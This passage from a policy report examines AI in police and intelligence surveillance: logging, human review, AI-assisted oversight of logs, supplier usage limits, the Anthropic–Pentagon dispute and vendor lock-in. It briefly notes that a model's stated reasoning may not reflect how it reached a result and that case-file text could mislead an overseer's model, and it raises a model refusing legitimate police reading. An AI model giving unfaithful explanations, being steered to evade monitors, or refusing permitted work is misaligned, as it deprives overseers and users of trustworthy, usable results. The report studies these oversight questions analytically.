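The log cannot show why the agent moved from one person to the next. Many models write out intermediate reasoning, but this text may not reflect what produced the result. It can also contain private information, according to earlier research cited in the survey on trustworthiness in reasoning. An agency that keeps the reasoning for inspectors therefore creates another store of personal data and needs a deadline for erasing it.

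Logging also depends on what counts as looking at someone's data. If a model reads a million messages and shows an officer forty, the log should record both the full set and the forty. Recording only the forty would hide the intrusion on everyone else whose messages the model read.

Software can also block an unlawful search instead of only recording it. In 2026 the Dutch services, the AIVD and MIVD, told their overseer that they were building an application that automatically ends access to bulk datasets when the permission expires. They also plan to extend their internal logging. The access block works equally well against an analyst and an AI agent, because it does not depend on how either chose the search.

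### Approving a tool with no fixed task

Prior consultation and impact assessments cover a particular system and its stated purpose. But a language model that a supervisor approved for translating chats can also rank the people in them, without any new software. The limit therefore has to apply to the tasks officers may give the model, and inspectors have to read the requests to check that officers comply. The same applies to legal limits on methods.

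Classifying AI by tool can also hide a risk. DHS rates its tip-sorting model as not high-impact, presumably because people still handle the tips. But the model identifies urgent cases for staff, who see its summary before they read the tip. If it misses a report of a child in danger, that report may wait behind less serious tips.

Documents give little protection if the agency can delete their contents. FedScoop reported in July 2026 that DHS had removed all the risk management information from its entry for one high-impact tool. The fields had previously contained only "in-progress". Horsley found a milder problem in New Zealand, where guidance on AI tools was scattered across the agencies' filing systems. He wants each tool to have a single, current and easily found source of information, which would help the agencies' own lawyers as much as his inspectors.

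### Human review of far more output

In the example of the million messages, checking the model's results for one question took 167 hours. If detectives ask 20 questions about the same phones, checking takes more than 3,300 hours, longer than it would take to read every message once. Either the force limits its questions or its officers stop checking properly.

Review also cannot restore a message that the model left out. In *Die Vermessung des Verdachts*, Trapp (2026) asks more broadly what changes when software increasingly helps determine what the state sees and focuses on.

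Thorne (2026), in *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI in court cases*, reports that by October 2026 forces in England and Wales had been told to pause some uses of generative AI, including preparing court statements, because of concerns about accuracy and where information came from. The pause suggests that the promise of a human check had not settled those concerns.

Horsley's evidence on this point is encouraging but limited. He had the "impression" that staff at both agencies understood the need to verify AI output, but an overseer also needs to know how many errors the staff catch.

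Review can still work if the agency plans it around the reviewers' time. If a unit has 40 hours a week for checking and each result takes two minutes, the software should deliver no more than 1,200 results a week. Each result should come with the original passage. For measures with serious consequences, such as a house search, an officer should build the case from the sources and treat the model's answer as a tip.

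### AI for the overseers

The same technology could help overseers, who have always had less time than the agencies they check. In the sampling example, inspectors needed about 900 hours to be reasonably sure of finding at least one of 14 misuses among 14,000 searches.

Suppose instead that a model compares every search with its case file. This would cost about €1,400 at 20,000 tokens per search and the prices assumed above. If the model catches 90 percent of the misuses and wrongly flags 2 percent of the proper searches, it would flag about 13 of the 14 misuses and 280 proper searches. Inspectors could check all of these in about 100 hours, a ninth of the time that sampling needs to find one misuse.

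The error rates are assumptions, and a supervisor would have to measure them by planting known misuses in the log. Even then, a model may accept a well-chosen false reason, just as a person might. If the police and the supervisor use the same model, both may overlook the same things. An officer could also write text into the case file that misleads the supervisor's model. Chen and colleagues tested this kind of trick as a defence against automated profilers.

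The idea of equipping overseers in this way predates current models. *Data-driven Intelligence Oversight* (Vieth-Ditlmann, 2019) proposed seven tools that could help oversight bodies move from reviewing paper to reviewing data. In a later study of data purchases, Interface, the think tank that published the paper, suggests that overseers test whether AI can review the services' contracts with private companies before anyone signs them.

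No European supervisor is publicly known to use a language model to check police or intelligence logs. So far, overseers have reviewed agencies' use of AI. *Canada’s spy watchdog to review security agencies’ use of artificial intelligence* (Bronskill, 2026), for example, reports that Canada's intelligence watchdog is examining how the country's security agencies define, use and oversee AI. One practical difficulty is that a supervisor cannot send secret case files to a commercial service, so it would need a model on its own secure computers. Horsley argues that agencies should build in procedures for independent oversight now, while they are still early in adopting AI. For log checks, this would mean storing requests, agents' searches and case numbers in a format that a supervisor's software can read.

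Better tools would not give a supervisor new powers. Germany's data protection commissioner could not use a model to check the BND's hacking orders, because the BND would not let her see them.

### Which safeguards survive

| Safeguard | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Excluding datasets from the platform | Carries over | A model cannot read what it cannot reach, provided the exclusion covers every route to the data |
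| Deadlines for sorting and erasing | Carry over | Faster sorting makes short deadlines easier to meet |
| Inspections and tests | Carry over | Inspectors can test a model with invented data and can use AI themselves |
| Binding orders and court review | Carry over | They depend on legal powers, which AI does not change |
| Legal thresholds and warrants | Need redesign | One decision can start months of analysis, so permission must expire and must name the people it covers |
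| Purpose limitation | Needs redesign | Inferred facts have no recorded origin, so software must mark them and link them to their source |
| Limits on methods, and prior consultation | Need redesign | One model performs many tasks, so approval must cover tasks as well as software |
| Logs | Need redesign | They must connect each of an agent's searches to an officer's request |
| Human review | Needs redesign | It works only if the agency limits output to what reviewers can check against the sources |
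| Removing names to protect identity | Fails as a technical barrier | Models can often identify people from what they write |
| Erasing only the original record | Fails | Summaries, embeddings, agents' memories and trained weights can preserve its contents |
| A model's own explanation as proof | Fails | The explanation may not describe how the model reached its result |
| The cost of analysts' time | Fails | A model can read a million messages for less than the price of a week's police work |

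## What AI suppliers can and cannot check

Police and intelligence agencies rarely build capable AI themselves. They buy or rent it from companies, which can write limits into the contract and refuse to serve an agency that breaks them. Such a refusal could achieve more as an agency becomes more dependent on a company, but that dependence also makes it harder for the state to control the company.

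### How a supplier could notice a breach

A supplier's terms include a usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with its models. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, had a special policy for the US Defense Department. That policy restricted mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), which summarises a court filing by the company.

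A supplier can train its model to refuse forbidden requests, and this works wherever the model runs. The supplier can also screen requests with a classifier, a program that labels each one as acceptable or suspicious, and have staff read the suspicious ones. It can do this only if it can see the requests.

Suppose an analyst has a year of location data bought from a broker. She asks a model which phones were at two demonstrations and where their owners sleep. A classifier would probably flag this request. If she instead asked about 5,000 phones one at a time, each request would look like an ordinary search for a suspect, and the supplier would notice the pattern only by comparing requests. Even then, the supplier could not tell whether the owners were Americans or whether a court had approved the search.

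Lack of context is a bigger obstacle to checking prompts than their volume. In a letter to the Defense Department, Democratic senator Warren (2026) cites the department's figure of "tens of millions" of prompts in five months. If a classifier wrongly flagged one in a thousand of 30 million prompts over that period, it would produce about 200 false alarms a day. At five minutes each, reading them would take about 17 hours a day, which three people could manage.

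A supplier may be unable to see how its model is used on a classified network. Anthropic told the court that once Claude runs on classified systems, the company "has no ability to access, alter, or shut it down". It was answering the suspicion that it could sabotage military operations, but if it has no access, it also cannot detect mass surveillance there. It has to rely on the model's trained refusals and the customer's word.

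The same is true if a European police force runs a model on its own servers. The force has good reason to do so, because a supplier's employee who reads a flagged request may see a rape victim's name. Confidentiality therefore conflicts with supervision by the supplier, and a public supervisor with the right to see the data is better placed to do the checking.

### Why the question arose in the United States

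Other checks in the US were weak. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, according to *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that reviews counter-terrorism programmes, never had the Dutch Investigatory Powers Commission's power to block surveillance. It lost its quorum in January 2025, when President Trump dismissed two members and the chair left as planned, leaving only one of five seats filled. According to The Record, staff could continue approved projects, but the board could not open or close any. In May a judge ruled the dismissals unlawful and ordered the board to take back the dismissed members who had sued, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members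 were improperly fired* (2025). The D.C. Circuit appeals court suspended that order on 1 July in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). In October it put the case on hold until the Supreme Court had ruled on a similar dismissal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025).

### The dispute over Claude

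In September 2025 the US Defense Department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic says it gave up every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January, Defense One (2026) reported that a new department strategy had made "any lawful use" standard wording for AI contracts. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms.

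Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused on 26 February. He wrote that where mass domestic surveillance is legal, this is only because the law has not caught up with AI, which can assemble scattered, harmless records into "a comprehensive picture of any person's life". He supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence, but argued that current models were too unreliable to select and attack targets without human involvement.

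Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two different laws. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the reasons Hegseth's department gave. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, cited Anthropic's refusal to allow all lawful uses and its ability to change the model's guardrails and weights. He also said he doubted that the software would keep working, because an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. Amodei said in a statement that the company had never objected to particular military operations.

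Two courts reached different results. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation. She found that the department had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and could not point to a credible threat, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with the company.

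On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that a supplier can be a supply chain risk under this broader law without a bad motive. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the department cannot keep using an old one forever. The judges also found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI safety. In her dissent, Judge Henderson argued that the law covers subversive and deceptive acts, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its restrictions. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the government's demands or be labelled a security threat.

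Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, since it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The second designation remains in force in the meantime.

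Neither court had to decide whether mass surveillance with AI is lawful. But under the appeals court's reading, a supplier that openly insists on a limit can lose far more than the contract in dispute. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic estimates its lost business in the billions of dollars. Other suppliers will weigh that before refusing a government's terms.

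### What other companies accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline ran out. The main clauses, quoted in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), let the department use the models "for all lawful purposes", but not for "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information. That wording does not rule out monitoring under some constraint, and Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called OpenAI's claim to have prevented mass surveillance "misleading at best".

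An amendment of 2 March is stricter. It prohibits deliberate tracking of US persons, including with purchased data, the gap in the law that Amodei had described. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use the service. But the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave open what happens to data on Americans that an agency collects while monitoring foreigners.

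OpenAI says later changes in the law cannot loosen its limits, because the contract refers to the laws as they stand today. The published clauses support this claim best for weapons, where they cite a directive by its exact date. For surveillance, they name statutes without specifying a version, and Congress has amended those statutes many times.

OpenAI runs the models in the cloud, controls the safety software, can update the classifiers and involves staff with security clearances. If these arrangements work as described, OpenAI can detect more than Anthropic could on classified systems. OpenAI can also terminate the contract if the department breaks it. Outsiders cannot check any of this, as The Intercept (2026) objected.

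Google agreed in April to looser terms. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* cites contract language, reported by The Information, under which the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". If the oversight condition also applies to surveillance, the contract would allow mass surveillance with a human supervisor. Google also has no right to veto lawful government decisions and must help adjust its safety filters on request.

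| Company | Limit on domestic surveillance | Control of the safety filters | What the company can do about a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (terms it insisted on) | No mass surveillance of Americans | Anthropic trains limits into each version | Little on classified systems, where it has no access |
| OpenAI | No deliberate surveillance of US persons, including with bought data | OpenAI | Detect it with classifiers and end the contract |
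| Google (as reported) | "Should not be used for" mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight | Google adjusts them at the government's request | No veto over lawful decisions |

By 1 May the department had agreements with eight companies for its classified networks. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) lists them as Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection, SpaceX (which now owns xAI) and Oracle. In July Warren complained that Congress had learned little about the contracts except that they allow "lawful operational use", and asked whether OpenAI's wording had changed since February. Overseers can't rely much on a limit that a company publishes if its customer can renegotiate it in secret.

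### Who should set the limits

The Defense Department argues that it must be able to use its software for every lawful purpose. Voters can remove a government but have no say in who runs an AI company. A supplier's limits can also stop a model from working when it is needed. The appeals court took seriously the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. Police could face a similar problem if a model trained to avoid sexual content refused to read messages that would lead them to an abused child.

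The reply is that declining work is different from governing. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions and may choose other contractors. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that Judge Lin's order respects the same distinction, since the department may reject Anthropic's terms but may not punish the company outside the contract for refusing to change them.

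Both arguments are sound. A supplier is entitled to refuse, but its refusal achieves little when the government can carry on with eight other suppliers. Employees have lost influence too. In 2018, employee protests led Google to give up Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the military. In 2026, close to 600 employees signed a letter against the new deal, but management went ahead, according to Fortune (2026).

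The democratic argument is also a reason for legislatures to write the limits themselves. Congress was far from doing so for military AI when Google signed its Pentagon deal, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). A clause permitting "any lawful use" protects people only as well as the law does. In Germany, such a clause would require compliance with the Federal Constitutional Court's thresholds for police analysis. The surveillance limits negotiated in Washington cover Americans, so they would not protect the witness in Marburg if an agency analysed her messages with the same model.

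### Why police buy platforms they may not be able to leave

German police have faced the problem of dependence mainly with Palantir. Esposito and Egbert (2026), in *Palantir und digitale Souveränität*, explain why forces still choose such products. Police IT systems have grown complex over many years, while pressure to analyse data faster and more fully keeps rising. A ready-made platform offers a quick solution, but the force can then come to depend on the supplier, its technology and the working structures that develop around it.

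Ulrich Kelber, Germany's former federal data protection commissioner, argues in *Gläserne Bürger:innen, abhängiger Staat* (2026) that large-scale AI analytics systems move power from citizens to the state, and from the democratically controlled state to private companies, in the worst case companies outside Europe. He wants open systems that independent bodies can inspect and that are subject only to European law.

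A European supplier would solve only part of this. Hannah Ruschemeier, a legal scholar, argues that proprietary software changes how police work from within, whatever the supplier's home country. It can remove bureaucratic delays that also served as checks. For example, if an officer has to ask another unit for a file, someone there can ask why she needs it, but on a shared platform she can open it without asking anyone.

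A supplier's home government can put pressure on it. Amodei wrote that the Defense Department had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic remove its safeguards. The department did not carry out the threat, but a European police force that relies on a US supplier's safeguards should assume that the US government may try to change them.

The Pentagon's switch away from Anthropic shows that a model is easier to replace than the platform it runs on. On 6 March the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, by 2 September. On 10 September Michael said that about 90 percent of the work on classified systems had moved to other models, and called it a mistake to have been "solely reliant on one model" (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The department had replaced the model on Palantir's platform months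 earlier and kept the platform. A German police force that wanted to leave Palantir would have to replace the platform, rebuild its data connections and saved charts, and retrain its users.

### What the Bavarian source-code review could show

Bavaria had the Fraunhofer Institute SIT examine the source code of VeRA, its Palantir platform, before introducing it. On the day of the 2023 constitutional ruling, interior minister Joachim Herrmann announced that the institute had finished and that the state's criminal police office had evaluated its report. According to Euro Security, he promised that VeRA would have no internet connection, which he said ruled out outside access and data leaks.

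Such a review can find a hidden function that sends data to an outside server, a password built into the program or a known security flaw. This is useful when the software comes from a company that the police cannot fully supervise. But the review covers only the version that the reviewers read, so each update requires another one. The reviewers also need to confirm that the police installed the reviewed version, for example by building the program from the reviewed code and comparing it with the installed copy.

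Source code also does not show which databases the police will connect, who will have access, how officers will use the results or how often the software is wrong. The institute could not estimate VeRA's false alarm rate. Keeping the network off the internet prevents remote access from there, but not copying by someone who works on the system.

Herrmann also promised that police would use VeRA only after parliament had passed a law for it. GFF says police broke this promise. An inspector could check that claim from logs and interviews, but not from the code.

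### What to demand in the contract

An agency has the most bargaining power before it signs, so the supervisor should see the draft contract. The agency should hold complete logs of officers' requests, the model's searches and the results, in a format the supervisor can read without the supplier's help. The supervisor could then run her own classifier over the requests and open the case file behind a suspicious one, which would give her the context that a supplier lacks. The contract should also require the supplier to tell the supervisor about any likely breach it detects. If the supplier only ended the service, the people affected, and often the public, would not learn what happened.

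The supervisor also needs the right to test the installed version with invented data and to publish the error rates. A supplier can reasonably ask her to keep its code and model weights confidential, but not the error rates.

Before changing a model, the supplier should give notice, say 30 days, and keep the old version available while the agency and the supervisor repeat their tests. If the old version misses 20 of 500 relevant messages in a test file and the new one misses 50, police should know this before they rely on the new one. The supplier should be able to install urgent security fixes without waiting, but should report them immediately.

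The contract must also allow the agency to leave its supplier. The agency should be able to export its records in an open format, along with the links between them, their source labels, the logs and the erasure dates. Without the labels and dates, a new platform could not apply purpose limitation or delete records on time. The old supplier should keep the service running during the move, as Amodei offered to do for the Pentagon, and then erase its copies. The agency can test these promises once a year by loading a sample export into another system, before a dispute forces it to move everything.
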